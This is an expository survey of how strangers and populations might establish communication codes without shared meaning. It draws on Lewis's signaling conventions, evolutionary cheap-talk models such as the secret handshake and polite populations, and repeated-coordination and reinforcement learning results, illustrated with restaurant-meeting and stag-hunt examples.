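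Without a precedent, Roberto and Susan cannot settle on a code by reasoning alone. To work out which code Susan will use, Roberto has to work out which code she expects him to use, and that depends on what she thinks he expects of her. Lewis shows how someone who has an expectation at any level of this chain can work back from it to a decision. But that expectation has to come from some experience or observation, and four meaningless marks do not provide it.

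Having a settled code of one's own doesn't help either. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions that coordinate her past and future selves. Susan and Roberto might each have marked restaurants in their diaries with the same four symbols for years, but their codes would match only by chance.

People can sometimes understand a new word the first time they hear it. Armstrong (2016), in *The problem of lexical innovation*, uses such cases to argue that linguistic conventions can change quickly. In one of his examples, a stranger out walking a dog says that Mupsy loves to greet strangers with a lick, and the listener understands that Mupsy is the dog. Armstrong thinks that a single use like this can establish a convention. Malcomson (2025), in *New Solutions, Old Problems*, objects that people don't commit to always using a word the same way. A child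 may call an Oreo a sandwich, for instance, and a parent talking to a waiter may use the word more narrowly. For strangers without a shared language, though, the most important part of the Mupsy example is that the listener already knows every other word in the sentence and can see the dog.

Malcomson goes further and argues that Lewis never had an adequate answer to Russell's objection. At the very least, the story of the sexton assumes that Revere is already watching the belfry, expects a signal, and has the same short list of possible attacks in mind as the sexton. Otherwise, he might not realise that a lantern was a message.

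Lepore and Stone point out that the regress can also end if the players have the same built-in responses. A honeybee's waggle dance tells other bees where to find nectar, although bees never agreed on a code or worked one out. Natural selection can give signals a meaning, and Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, argues that it explains simple communication better than rational choice does. Two strangers with the same inherited responses could understand each other at their first meeting. But they would have to come from the same stock, and some evidence suggests that different bee species dance differently.

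### Signals that seem to need no code

Two strangers might still find a signal they both understand without a convention, for example one that resembles what it stands for. If each of the four buttons carried a picture of a different restaurant, Susan and Roberto would probably match the pictures to the restaurants in the same way, and a single message would raise their chance of meeting from 1/4 to nearly 1. This gain would come from talking, because the restaurants would still be alike and Roberto would have to guess without a message.

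A single resemblance can make talk unnecessary. If only one button carried a picture, Susan could press it and they could both go to that restaurant. But if Roberto could see the buttons too, they could both go there without Susan pressing it, because it would stand out as the only restaurant with a picture.

Susan could also knock one to four times on a wall, which sounds the same to both of them whatever names they give to numbers. If the restaurants stood in a row, three knocks would suggest the third one, but Roberto might just as easily count from the other end, so they would meet half the time. They could do equally well without knocking if each picked one of the two end restaurants at random. A resemblance between signals and places makes talk worthwhile only if it makes one code stand out more clearly than it makes one place stand out.

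Resemblance also depends on what people notice. Smith (1998), in *Language, conventionality of*, accepts that onomatopoeic words have a natural connection with what they stand for, but says few words are like this. Even a perfect picture does not show what to do about the thing in it. Roberto must still assume that Susan is showing him where she is going, not where she has just been or a restaurant she wants to avoid.

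Pointing has similar limits. Roberto must see both Susan's hand and the restaurant, and he must know to follow the line from her finger. Then he has to decide whether she means "let's meet there" or merely "look at that". Their wish to meet makes the first reading much more likely, so pointing works well for two people on the same street, though it wouldn't for people who can only exchange marks on a screen.

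People can tell silence from noise on any channel without having names for them, but the contrast doesn't determine which option each one stands for. People may still find one code more natural if one option is the normal state of affairs. In Lewis's story, the British may not be coming at all, and a dark belfry seems the obvious signal for that. Revere would have to share the sexton's idea of what is normal, and he would also have to know that the sexton was at his post, because the belfry would also be dark if the sexton were asleep. When the choice is among four equally good restaurants, no option is the normal one, so silence has no natural meaning. In the stag hunt, silence could stand for hunting hares as usual, and a noise would then suggest hunting the stag, but a hare hunter would have just as much reason to make the noise.

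Differences in cost between signals can help players choose a code. Suppose that the right defence is worth 10 to Revere and the sexton together, a second lantern costs them 1, and the British come by land 80 per cent of the time. If two lanterns mean "by sea", the average cost is 0.2 and they are left with 9.8. If two lanterns mean "by land", they are left with 9.2. Both codes are still equilibria, but the first is now better, so two people who knew the odds and the costs might both choose it. A difference in cost would not help Susan and Roberto, because all the restaurants are equally likely destinations and an expensive mark could stand for any of them.

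In the stag hunt, a visible sacrifice can reveal a player's intentions in a way that free messages can't. If Artemis threw away 1.5 of her own payoff in front of Calliope and then hunted hares, she would get at most 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. She could have been sure of at least 7 by throwing away nothing and hunting hares. If both hunted stag, she would get 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. So the sacrifice makes sense only if she intends to hunt stag and expects Calliope to join her. Any amount between 1 and 2 would work too. Game theorists call this kind of inference forward induction.

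Artemis's sacrifice needs no shared code, and it also gives Calliope a reason to trust her. But Calliope must know the payoffs, see how much Artemis gave up, and believe that she did it deliberately and for a good reason, since an accidental loss would look much the same. The signal is also no longer cheap talk, since it works only because Artemis gives something up.

The last possibility is a joint coin toss. Susan and Roberto each press one of two buttons at random to send a mark, and both then check whether the marks match. They have to see the same marks, but they don't have to know what either mark means. If Roberto's screen swapped the marks that Susan sent and left his own unchanged, he would see a match whenever she saw a mismatch.

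Even with a screen they could both rely on, Susan and Roberto would need a rule for using the result. With two restaurants, a match could send them to the first and a mismatch to the second, or the other way round. If each picked a rule at random, they would meet half the time, the same as without the coin. With four restaurants they would need two tosses, and there are 24 ways to pair the four possible results with the restaurants. Pat and Chris could use a coin to share the opera and the fight fairly, but only because they had already agreed which result meant the opera. Susan and Roberto have nothing to share out, so if they could agree on a rule, they could just as easily agree on a restaurant.

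## Can a population give words a meaning by trial and error?

Two strangers who meet once have no precedent to follow, but a population can build up precedents over thousands of meetings. Evolutionary game theory studies how this might happen without assuming that players reason about each other. In its models, members of a population meet in pairs and repeatedly play the same game, each following a fixed strategy. Strategies that earn more become more common, because people copy them or because animals that use them have more offspring. Occasionally a few newcomers, whom biologists call mutants, arrive with a strategy that nobody was using, which either spreads or dies out.

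Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, use this game as their example.

| | Partner plays GOOD | Partner plays BAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays GOOD** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays BAD** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without talk, a population can get stuck playing BAD. A newcomer who plays GOOD gets 0 whenever she meets a BAD player, so GOOD players do better than BAD players only if they make up more than a third of the population.

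### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, showed how a much smaller group of newcomers can spread through a population that plays BAD. Suppose the newcomers share a costless signal that nobody else uses, which Robson called a "secret handshake". They play GOOD with anyone who gives the signal and BAD with everyone else. A BAD player still gets 1 from every meeting. A newcomer gets 1 from BAD players and 2 from other newcomers, which averages 1 + ε if newcomers make up a share ε of the population. This is above 1 however small ε is, so the newcomers spread.

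The signal needs no earlier meaning, but the newcomers have to arrive with the same signal and the same rule for responding to it, so they already share a small code. The argument shows that such a code would spread, but not how several players came to have it at once.

The handshake is also easier to abuse in some games than in others. In the GOOD and BAD game, an impostor who gives the signal and then plays BAD gets 0 from a genuine handshaker, so she gains nothing by faking. In Aumann's stag hunt, an impostor who gives the signal and hunts hare gets 8 from each handshaker she meets, and the handshaker gets 0. Handshakers do better than impostors only if they make up more than 7/8 of the players who give the signal. Calliope faced the same threshold when she had to decide whether to believe a promise in English.

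### How an unused message can drift into use

Kim and Sobel's explanation doesn't need a group of newcomers who share a code. They divide the population into two equal groups, one for each role in the game, and in each round everyone in one group plays everyone in the other. The two players in a pair send messages at the same time and then act. After each round, one player may change her strategy.

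Suppose there are two messages, \* and #. Everyone sends \* and plays BAD whatever she hears, so # is unused. The population can then escape in four steps.

1. A player changes her response to # from BAD to GOOD. Since nobody sends #, her payoff stays at 1. Other players may make the same change, or reverse it, for no reason at all. This is drift.
2. At some point, more than half of the players in one group would respond to # with GOOD. A player in the other group who sends # and plays GOOD now averages more than 1.
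3. Her strategy spreads through her group. In the other group, anyone who still answers # with BAD gets 0 from these players, so those who answer with GOOD do better.
4. Once every pair plays GOOD, everyone gets 2, and no change of strategy can improve on that.

Kim and Sobel make four assumptions about how players change strategies. Only one player changes at a time. Someone with the lowest payoff in her group always has some chance of being that player. The player who changes may adopt any strategy that does at least as well as her old one against the current population, including strategies nobody has tried before, which allows drift. She never adopts one that does worse, which keeps the population at the good outcome once it gets there.

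Their theorem covers games of common interest, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other possible pair. If there are at least two messages, the population reaches that best outcome with probability one and then stays there. The theorem applies to the meeting game and even to Aumann's stag hunt, since both players prefer 9 each to any other outcome. Trial and error with meaningless messages can therefore lead a population to the best outcome in the stag hunt, which Aumann doubted that a promise in plain English could do.

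Drift is much less reliable in the stag hunt. Suppose everyone hunts hare and a share x of the listeners have drifted towards answering # with stag. A hare hunter who sends # gets 8x + 7(1 − x), or 7 + x, which is more than 7 as soon as a single listener has drifted. An honest stag hunter who sends # gets 9x, which is more than 7 only when x is above 7/9. Impostors therefore gain from sending # long before honest stag hunters do, and a listener who answers an impostor with stag gets 0 instead of 7.

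The theorem still holds because it requires only that a successful path be possible. Given unlimited time, all the listeners will eventually happen to drift before any hare hunter takes advantage. Kim and Sobel don't say how long this takes, but they warn that it could be slow, since the path in their proof requires one group to change while the other stays the same.

Outside games of common interest, drift can keep a population's behaviour changing forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, one group may drift towards cooperating when it hears an unused message. Players in the other group then send that message and cheat, until the first group goes back to cheating too. Kim and Sobel prove that every efficient payoff keeps recurring in such games, but they don't show how often. They also concede that even players of limited rationality should be able to avoid some of these responses, since cooperating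 is a mistake after any message.

The prediction is sharper if only one group can speak. The population must then end up at the speakers' favourite outcome if that outcome is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would do worse by changing her action alone. A population of Pats who speak and Chrises who listen would therefore go to the opera, as in Lo's analysis.

### When every message is already in use

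Both the handshake and Kim and Sobel's path require an unused message. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, show how a population can have no unused message and settle slightly below the best payoff. They assume a single population of interchangeable members, so nobody is player one or player two.

Suppose the members use n messages and send each equally often. Two players both play GOOD if their messages differ and both play BAD if their messages are the same. The members also play BAD against anyone who sends a message outside these n. Banerjee and Weibull call the messages in such a group "polite" to each other.

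Two players send the same message with probability 1/n. Their average payoff is therefore

(1/n) × 1 + (1 − 1/n) × 2 = 2 − 1/n.

The same behaviour in Aumann's stag hunt gives 7/n + 9(1 − 1/n), or 9 − 2/n.

| Messages in use | Chance of sending the same message | Average payoff, GOOD and BAD game | Average payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.75 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 8.8 |
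| 100 | 1% | 1.99 | 8.98 |

A small group of newcomers can't improve on this. Nearly all their meetings are with existing members. Whichever of the n messages a newcomer sends, the existing member sends the same one with probability 1/n and plays BAD, so the newcomer gets at most 1. She gets at most 2 when the messages differ, so she can average at most 2 − 1/n, and she does so only if she responds to messages exactly as the existing members do. Sending a message other than these n would get her only 1.

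Newcomers who respond as the existing members do can get at most 2 − 1/n from each other, which is what everyone else gets. They get 1 whenever they send the same message, and this happens least often if they spread their messages evenly. If they all sent \* to recognise each other, they would get only 1 from each other. If they also agreed to answer \* with GOOD, they would do worse against every existing member who sends \*.

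Banerjee and Weibull call this kind of resistance neutral stability. A strategy is neutrally stable if it is a best reply to itself and does at least as well against any other best reply as that reply does against itself. In the GOOD and BAD game, the only neutrally stable outcomes besides those of the polite populations are the ones where everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 2.

Drift can still undermine some of these populations. Playing BAD against an unused message doesn't affect a player's payoff, so players may gradually stop doing it. Banerjee and Weibull accept that this eventually lets new messages in, but they think it would take a very long time, and that the medium run matters more for many economic questions. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, worked out what survives both drift and small invasions. In the GOOD and BAD game with n available messages, either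 everyone gets 2, or the population politely uses all n messages and gets 2 − 1/n, which is nearly efficient when n is large.

Schlag says these players face a "meeting dilemma", because each does better against people who send a different message than against people who send the same one. The dilemma disappears if the players can tell who is player one and who is player two. Newcomers can then send \* as player one and # as player two, so they always send different messages when they meet each other. They get 2 from those meetings and still do as well as anyone against existing members. For interchangeable players, Kim and Sobel recover their result by assuming at least two messages for each individual (two thousand for a population of a thousand), so that there are always enough unused ones.

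The messages in a polite population work more like badges than announcements of what the sender will do. Banerjee and Weibull suggest they could equally be feathers or clothes. Such badges are useful when players want to do different things. Hurkens and Schlag's *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models* (1999) gives the example of two people who reach a door together, where one has to hold it and the other has to go through first. Suppose each gets 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 otherwise. Without messages, interchangeable players succeed half the time. With n messages, they can number the messages and let whoever sends the higher number go first. They then have to guess only when they send the same number, so they succeed with probability 1 − 1/(2n), or seven times in eight with four messages.

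A large vocabulary doesn't always bring a population close to the best outcome. Suppose two players each choose one of three actions, and if they choose the same one, they get 10, 2 or 1 each, depending on the action. Schlag shows that a population can settle on the action worth 1 when the players send identical messages and the action worth 2 when they send different ones. With ten messages the average payoff is 1.9, and it stays below 2 however many messages there are, though the players could each get 10.

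Hurkens and Schlag point out that such a population is fragile. With ten messages, newcomers who use one of them as a handshake for the best action need to make up only 2 per cent of the population to do better than everyone else. In the GOOD and BAD game, such newcomers would need to make up more than a third, however many messages there were. If the vocabulary is large, only populations with payoffs close to the best possible can withstand a sizeable invasion. Hurkens and Schlag don't find the inefficient populations especially plausible as descriptions of real behaviour. The theory doesn't match the common belief that talk works, and they take this gap as a sign that communication involves more than cheap talk.

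### Noise, commitment and labels

Small changes to the model can remove the polite populations. Bhaskar (1998), whose work Banerjee and Weibull summarise, lets players know their roles and assumes that any message may arrive as a different one. Every message is then received sometimes, so none is unused. Punishing a strange message can also lower a player's payoff, because the message may have come from an ordinary player and been garbled. As a result, only the efficient outcome survives. According to Vyrastekova's *Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk* (2002), the result allows for infinitely many messages and concerns the limit in which errors become vanishingly rare.

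Hurkens and Schlag keep the single population of interchangeable players but let players make commitments before the game. In one version, a player can publicly commit to an action. In the other, she can make herself unable to react to messages, for instance by staying away from the conversation, without revealing what she will do. In both versions, only the efficient outcome is stable.

It works because a polite population can't use these options the way it uses ordinary messages. Politeness requires a player to adjust her action to what she hears, which a committed player can't do. Someone committed to BAD can never get more than 1, so the option to commit stays unused in an inefficient population, and responses to it can drift towards GOOD. A player then gains by committing to GOOD. Even staying out of the conversation can come to mean that a player will choose GOOD.

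Hurkens and Schlag also studied two messages that name the two actions and bind the sender with some fixed probability, where the listener can't tell whether the sender is bound. In the GOOD and BAD game, these messages guarantee efficiency only if the probability is between 1/3 and 1/2. Below 1/3, the polite population survives. Above 1/2, a population in which everyone says "BAD" and plays BAD survives, because more than half the people a newcomer meets are bound to play BAD.

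An outsider could also help by giving the two players different labels before they talk, such as "first" and "second". If the labels always differ, only the efficient outcome is stable. But if there is any chance that both players get the same label, a population can keep ignoring the labels, and the inefficient outcomes become stable again.

### Risk and lying return

None of these results depends on how risky the good outcome is. Blume (1996), in *Communication, Risk and Efficiency in Games*, traces this to the assumption that only a few players change at a time, so each newcomer knows almost exactly what population she is facing. Blume instead lets many players change at once and finds that risk then matters, even though the messages have no prior meaning.

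In Blume's main example, one group sends either \* or #, and the other group only listens. In each round, every player keeps her strategy with probability one half and otherwise switches to a best reply to what the other group did in the last round. From any starting point, the population reaches a state in which all speakers hunt stag and every listener answers at least one of the two messages with stag. Whether it stays in such states depends on the game.

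Drift can leave half the listeners hunting stag only when they hear \*, and the other half only when they hear #. Whichever message a speaker sends, half the listeners will then hunt stag. In Aumann's game, hare is the better choice at even odds, so the speaker switches to hare and the population leaves the good outcome. In a game that pays each player 3 if both play GOOD, 1 if both play BAD and 0 if they mismatch, the same split gives her an average of 1.5 from GOOD and 0.5 from BAD, so she keeps playing GOOD and the population never leaves the good outcome.

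Blume shows that with two messages, the good outcome is secure in a symmetric two-action game if it is risk-dominant. More messages make it less secure, because listeners have more ways to disagree about which one calls for GOOD. Suppose Kim and Sobel's game has m messages, each listener plays GOOD in response to only one of them, and the listeners are evenly split over which one. A speaker then gets 2/m on average from GOOD and (m − 1)/m from BAD, so BAD is better when there are four or more messages. A large vocabulary harms Blume's speakers because they can't tell which message will work, whereas it helped Schlag's players by making them less likely to send the same message.

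Blume also finds that communication is more effective when both players speak. In that case, neither risk nor the number of messages matters, but only if the messages have a little prior meaning. For example, players might get a tiny bonus when their messages signal agreement on an equilibrium and they then play it. If the messages have no prior meaning, Blume's method makes no prediction for two speakers.

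In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Pre-Play Communication and Efficiency in Games*, Amaya (2004) presents a model in which lying causes trouble for a different reason. Amaya assumes that people can change what they say much faster than what they are able to do. For example, a firm may need a new factory before it can join a big project, but it can change its announcements at any time.

Suppose everyone in a population can hunt only hare, and a few newcomers arrive who can hunt either hare or stag. The newcomers try a secret handshake, a signal that lets them recognise each other and hunt stag together. In Aumann's game, the hare hunters copy the signal at once, because a hare hunter gets 8 when her partner hunts stag and only 7 when her partner hunts hare. The newcomers can no longer recognise each other, so they go back to hunting hare. If a hare hunter instead gets only 6 when her partner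 hunts stag, she sends a different signal to avoid attracting stag hunters, and the handshake succeeds.

Amaya proves that only the efficient outcome is stable if the game is self-signaling, and that both outcomes are stable if it is not. The table compares this with Blume's result for one speaker and two messages, using three versions of the stag hunt that Blume discusses. In all three, hunting stag together yields 9 and hunting hare together yields 7.

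| Payoff from hunting stag alone | Payoff from hunting hare when the other hunts stag | Chance of stag above which stag is better | Blume | Amaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 87.5% | Stag not secure | Stag and hare both stable |
| 6.9 | 8 | 9.1% | Stag secure | Stag and hare both stable |
| 0 | 6 | 70% | Stag not secure | Only stag stable |

Blume's speakers want to be understood, but their listeners use different codes, and the riskier it is to hunt stag, the surer a speaker must be that she has picked the right message. Amaya's newcomers have a problem with trust instead, because a signal that everyone understands is worth copying. Trial and error can therefore fail because messages are unclear or because they can't be trusted, and a game that avoids one problem may still have the other.

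Amaya's result depends on words changing faster than actions. If the signal were a physical trait that changed more slowly than behaviour, the incumbents couldn't copy it in time, and the handshake would work in Aumann's game too. The result also depends on treating a population as stable when newcomers merely do as well as everyone else. Such newcomers could accumulate until there were enough of them to succeed. Amaya answers that keeping equipment for two kinds of hunting probably takes slightly more resources than keeping it for one, which would be enough to stop them accumulating.

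Vyrastekova finds that when everyone copies whoever did best in the last round and occasionally makes a mistake, the population ends up at the efficient equilibrium if there are enough messages to choose from, and at the risk-dominant one if there are few. Some players hunt stag only with people who sent the same message as they did. Others send messages at random and always hunt the same animal. If there are m messages, a hare hunter who picks one at random fools a player of the first kind with probability 1/m. But the model leaves out the players who cause the problem in Amaya's model, hare hunters who deliberately copy the right message.

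### A slight preference for honesty

Demichelis and Weibull approach the trust problem by giving players a shared language, so that everyone knows which actions fit which messages, and a slight preference for honesty. Players care first about their payoffs, but if two strategies give the same payoff, they prefer the one that stays closer to what they said. When both players speak in a symmetric coordination game, these assumptions make the efficient outcome the only evolutionarily stable one.

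In a comment on the paper, Heller (2014) showed that the result comes from using honesty purely as a tie-breaker, not from small costs of lying as such. We can see the difference by adding the English messages "GOOD", "BAD" and "hello" to Kim and Sobel's game. The players are polite in Banerjee and Weibull's sense, so they play GOOD after different messages and BAD after identical ones. A player who says "hello" never lies. One who says "GOOD" lies when her partner says it too, because she then plays BAD. One who says "BAD" lies whenever her partner says anything else, because she then plays GOOD.

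If honesty only breaks ties, the three messages must earn the same payoff, so players send each a third of the time. But then everyone would rather say "hello", since it earns the same payoff and involves no lies, so the polite population can't last.

If each lie lowers the liar's payoff by 0.03, players can compensate by sending the messages that involve lies slightly less often, because the sender of a rarer message is less likely to meet someone sending the same one. When they say "hello" 34.3 per cent of the time, "GOOD" 33.3 per cent and "BAD" 32.3 per cent, all three messages earn the same average payoff after the penalty for lying. The polite population survives with an average payoff of about 1.66, compared with 1.67 when there is no penalty.

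So a small aversion to lying may change very little, even though it is natural to assume that people have one. Both versions also assume a shared language. They concern whether players keep their word once the population has somehow given the words a meaning.

### From a population to two strangers

In Kim and Sobel's model, the message that moves the population to GOOD may not keep its meaning for long. For a while, # works as an invitation to play GOOD. Once everyone plays GOOD with everyone else, the players no longer need an invitation. They can all go back to sending \*, and their responses to # can drift again. The population ends up with a lasting habit of playing GOOD but not a lasting language.

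The meeting game shows this even more clearly. A population might learn to go to Eatery 2 whatever anyone says, or it might use \* for Eatery 2 and # for Eatery 3. Both habits get everyone the best possible payoff, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. With at least two messages, the population can drift from one restaurant to another without anyone missing a meeting. A code is more likely to last if its messages carry information that players repeatedly need, as the lanterns did for Paul Revere.

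The theorems also don't cover two people from different populations. Suppose Susan's town and Roberto's town have each solved the meeting game separately, and the same four restaurants have branches in both. If each town settled on one restaurant by chance, Susan and Roberto would each have a firm expectation about where to meet, but their expectations would match with probability 1/4, no better than if they had guessed.

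They also can't repeat the process in a single meeting. Even in the GOOD and BAD game, a newcomer gains from sending an unused message only if more than half of the people she might meet have already drifted towards the right response. The message must also be nearly free, because if it cost more than 1 to send, nobody would gain by using it to move from BAD to GOOD. And if Susan visits Roberto's town and sends a mark that nobody there uses, the theory puts no limit on how Roberto responds, because his response to that mark had never affected anyone's payoff before she arrived.

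## How long does it take two strangers to build a code?

A population needs thousands of meetings to build its precedents. Two people who keep meeting each other can be much faster, because every attempt adds to a history that both of them know. Suppose Susan and Roberto try to have dinner together every day, and afterwards each finds out where the other went. They still have no common names for the restaurants, but once they have met, both can think of one as "the place where we met yesterday".

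### The first match as a precedent

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies the best way for two players with identical interests to use such a history. Each player can tell the options apart, but neither knows what the other calls them, so they can't rely on a plan like "go to the first one on the list". In the simplest case, each player picks one of two restaurants at random, and they meet with probability 1/2. They keep choosing at random until they meet, then return to that restaurant every day.

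After a miss, the two players have at most an even chance of meeting on the next try. They miss again if both return to where they were, or if both switch and so swap places. They meet only if exactly one of them switches. Nothing distinguishes the players, so suppose each switches with the same probability s. The chance of meeting is then 2s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when s is 1/2.

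The chance that they first meet on day k is therefore (1/2)^k, and the average wait is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 days.

They miss one dinner on average before they meet. The chance that they still have not met after ten days is about one in a thousand.

A third restaurant makes the search faster. The two strangers meet on the first day with probability 1/3. If they don't, exactly one restaurant is left untried, and they can both go there on the second day. The average wait falls to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or 1⅔ days.

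With four restaurants, a miss leaves two untried ones, so neither stands out. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, analyse a rule they call "wait-or-move". After the first miss, each player tosses a coin every day to choose between her own first choice and the other player's, as in the shortcut for players who name places at the same moment. They then need two more days on average. With m restaurants, the average wait is 1/m × 1 + (1 − 1/m) × 3, which is 3 − 2/m. The average stays below three days even with a thousand restaurants, whereas two people who guessed afresh every day would need a thousand days on average.

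| Restaurants | Shortest possible average wait (days) | Days within which some rule guarantees a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 |

The guarantees come from a different rule, under which the players avoid every restaurant that either has tried. Each miss rules out two restaurants, so an odd number eventually leaves one where they must meet. An even number may leave none, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no rule can guarantee a meeting when the number is even. With six or more restaurants, wait-or-move is the only rule with the shortest average wait.

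### Continuing a precedent

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that once Susan and Roberto have met at one of two restaurants, they can meet every day either by both going back to it or by both alternating between the two. Going back seems the obvious plan, but one successful dinner doesn't tell either of them which plan the other has in mind, and if Susan goes back while Roberto alternates, they miss each other.

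With three restaurants the problem disappears. After the players meet on the first day, the other two restaurants still look alike, so returning to where they met is the only plan certain to work. But Goyal and Janssen conclude that in most cases players can learn to coordinate only if they already share some convention about how to learn.

The ambiguity that Lewis noted in precedents also arises when the setting changes. In *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination*, Leshno and Sudan (2013) give the example of two business travellers who meet at one of two equally good restaurants in Denver but still don't know where to meet in Salt Lake City.

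Kuusisto and Rönnholm reply that where the best rule is unique, rational players should adopt it. But their games end at the first match, so they don't have to say what the players should do next. Uniqueness may not be enough for real people either. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found that people learned in the best way when the task was easy and they had little information. Irrelevant information and harder tasks hindered learning, and people did not always use the best strategy even when there was only one. Most pairs would probably try going back before alternating because it is simpler, though Goyal and Janssen are right that logic alone doesn't favour it.

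### From a place to a code

Susan and Roberto's buttons are useful when Susan's destination changes from day to day and only she knows it, because the two can't just keep returning to the same restaurant. Suppose she is equally likely to be in the north or the south of the town, and can send either \* or # before Roberto sets out. There are two possible codes, and the players meet if they use the same one. Leshno and Sudan note that this is the same problem as choosing between two restaurants. After a miss, exactly one player has to change codes, so if each tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, they have a common code after two days on average.

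With four marks and four restaurants there are 24 possible codes, and one successful dinner settles the meaning of only one mark. It helps if Susan keeps her code fixed and Roberto learns it. He has to guess the first time he sees each of the first three marks, but he learns what the mark means whether or not he guesses right. He misses her with probability 3/4 on the first mark, 2/3 on the second and 1/2 on the third, and he gets the fourth by elimination. On average, they miss 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.9, dinners while he learns the code. If her four destinations are equally likely, Roberto will know the whole code after 4⅓ days on average.

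He learns this quickly because he finds out where Susan was. If he found out only that he had missed her, he would have to rule out restaurants one at a time, and they would miss 1½ dinners on average, instead of 3/4, just to learn the first mark.

The plan also requires one player to keep the same code while the other adapts. If Susan changed her code to fit Roberto's last guess while he changed his to fit hers, they could keep swapping codes without matching, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. Either player could adapt. Roberto, the listener, could learn what Susan's marks mean, or Susan could learn how he reads them.

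### What a partial language saves

Players without common names for their options may still notice the same structure. *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) shows how much this can help. In its experiment, two players see a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white, and win if they pick the same one. Each player sees the disk at a random rotation and possibly flipped, so they can't coordinate on "the top one". In one version the two black sectors are not next to each other, so exactly one white sector has a black one on each side.

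| What both players notice | Best chance of matching in one round | Shortest average wait over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither colour nor arrangement | 20% | 2.33 rounds |
| Colour only | 50% | 1.67 rounds |
| Colour and arrangement | 100% | 1 round |

The waiting times follow from the same reasoning as for the restaurants. Players who notice only colour should pick a black sector if they have a single round, because there are only two. If they will keep playing on the same disk, they should start with white. If they pick different white sectors, they can both choose the third in the next round.

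Blume and Gneezy tested the disk in five sessions with 30 people each. They sometimes asked participants to match their own choice instead of a partner's, and even then some failed. People also chose differently when they had a partner, which suggests that some saw the special sector but doubted that the other player would. They then let some players choose between the disk game and an outside payoff. Giving up that payoff works like Artemis's sacrifice before the stag hunt, because it suggests that the player has spotted the special sector. Partners who knew that a player had given up the payoff were more likely to pick the special sector.

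Blume (1998), in *Coordination and Learning with a Partial Language*, argues that players who start without a common language can still say new things about new situations by relying on structure they both know. Suppose Susan may go to any of nine restaurants, one for each combination of three cuisines and three districts. If she gives each restaurant an unrelated mark, there are 362,880 possible codes, and Roberto needs to see eight marks in use before he can work out the ninth. If both know that the first symbol of each message stands for the cuisine and the second for the district, there are only 36. Roberto then needs to see only two messages that differ in both symbols, because he can work out the third cuisine and the third district by elimination and understand the other seven messages the first time he sees them.

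Blume (2004), in *A Learning-Efficiency Explanation of Structure in Language*, proposes that this saving may help explain why sentences consist of reusable parts. Houser and Yang (2020), in *Learning Language*, tested the idea by varying the incentives in a coordination game so that different groups developed different kinds of language. People learned languages with reusable parts faster, but they sometimes settled on a language that took more observations to learn, if a simple rule could describe it.

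### Learning from rewards alone

So far Susan and Roberto have reasoned about each other and remembered what happened. They can also build a code by doing more of whatever has worked. Researchers usually study this with Lewis's signaling game, in which a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver has to act on it. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the learning process using urns of balls.

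Susan has one urn for days when she is in the north and another for days when she is in the south, and each starts with one ball marked \* and one marked #. Roberto has an urn for each mark, and each starts with one ball for north and one for south. Every day Susan draws a ball from the urn for her location and sends that mark. Roberto draws from the urn for the mark he receives and goes where the ball tells him. Both put their balls back. If they meet, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If they miss each other, the urns stay as they were.

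At first they meet half the time. A run might begin like this.

| Day | Susan's location | Mark | Roberto goes | Result | Chance of meeting the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | \* | North | Meet | 51.4% |
| 2 | South | \* | North | Miss | 51.4% |
| 3 | South | # | South | Meet | 55.6% |
| 4 | North | \* | North | Meet | 58.7% |
| 5 | South | # | South | Meet | 62.5% |

After five days, the urn for north holds three \* balls and one #, and the other three urns have the same 3 to 1 split in favour of one code. The players meet on a given day if both draw the more common ball, with probability (3/4)², or both draw the rarer one, with probability (1/4)², so their chance of meeting is 62.5 per cent.

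This is a slow way to learn. If every success supports the same code, and the two places come up equally often, the players need 16 successes before their chance of meeting reaches 82 per cent and 196 before it reaches 98 per cent. Two people who tossed coins to choose between the two codes would usually settle on the same one within a few days. But players using the urns don't have to know that there is a code, or even that there is another player.

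### Why two marks are enough for two places

According to *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that this process eventually produces a perfect code when there are two states, two signals and two acts. The argument is easier to follow with a formula. Each success adds the same kind of pairing to Susan's urns and to Roberto's, so four numbers describe everything. Let a be the number of balls linking north with \*, b north with #, c south with \*, and d south with #. The chance of meeting is

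½ [a²/((a + b)(a + c)) + b²/((a + b)(b + d)) + c²/((c + d)(a + c)) + d²/((c + d)(b + d))].

With a and d at 3 and b and c at 1, this gives the 62.5 per cent in the table.

Once the urns hold many balls, a single day hardly changes their proportions, so we can follow the average direction of change. A pairing's share grows if it works more often than average and shrinks if it works less often. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the formula shows that, on average, these changes never lower the chance of meeting. The chance stops rising only if the code is perfect or if Roberto can learn nothing from the marks about where Susan is, in which case they meet half the time.

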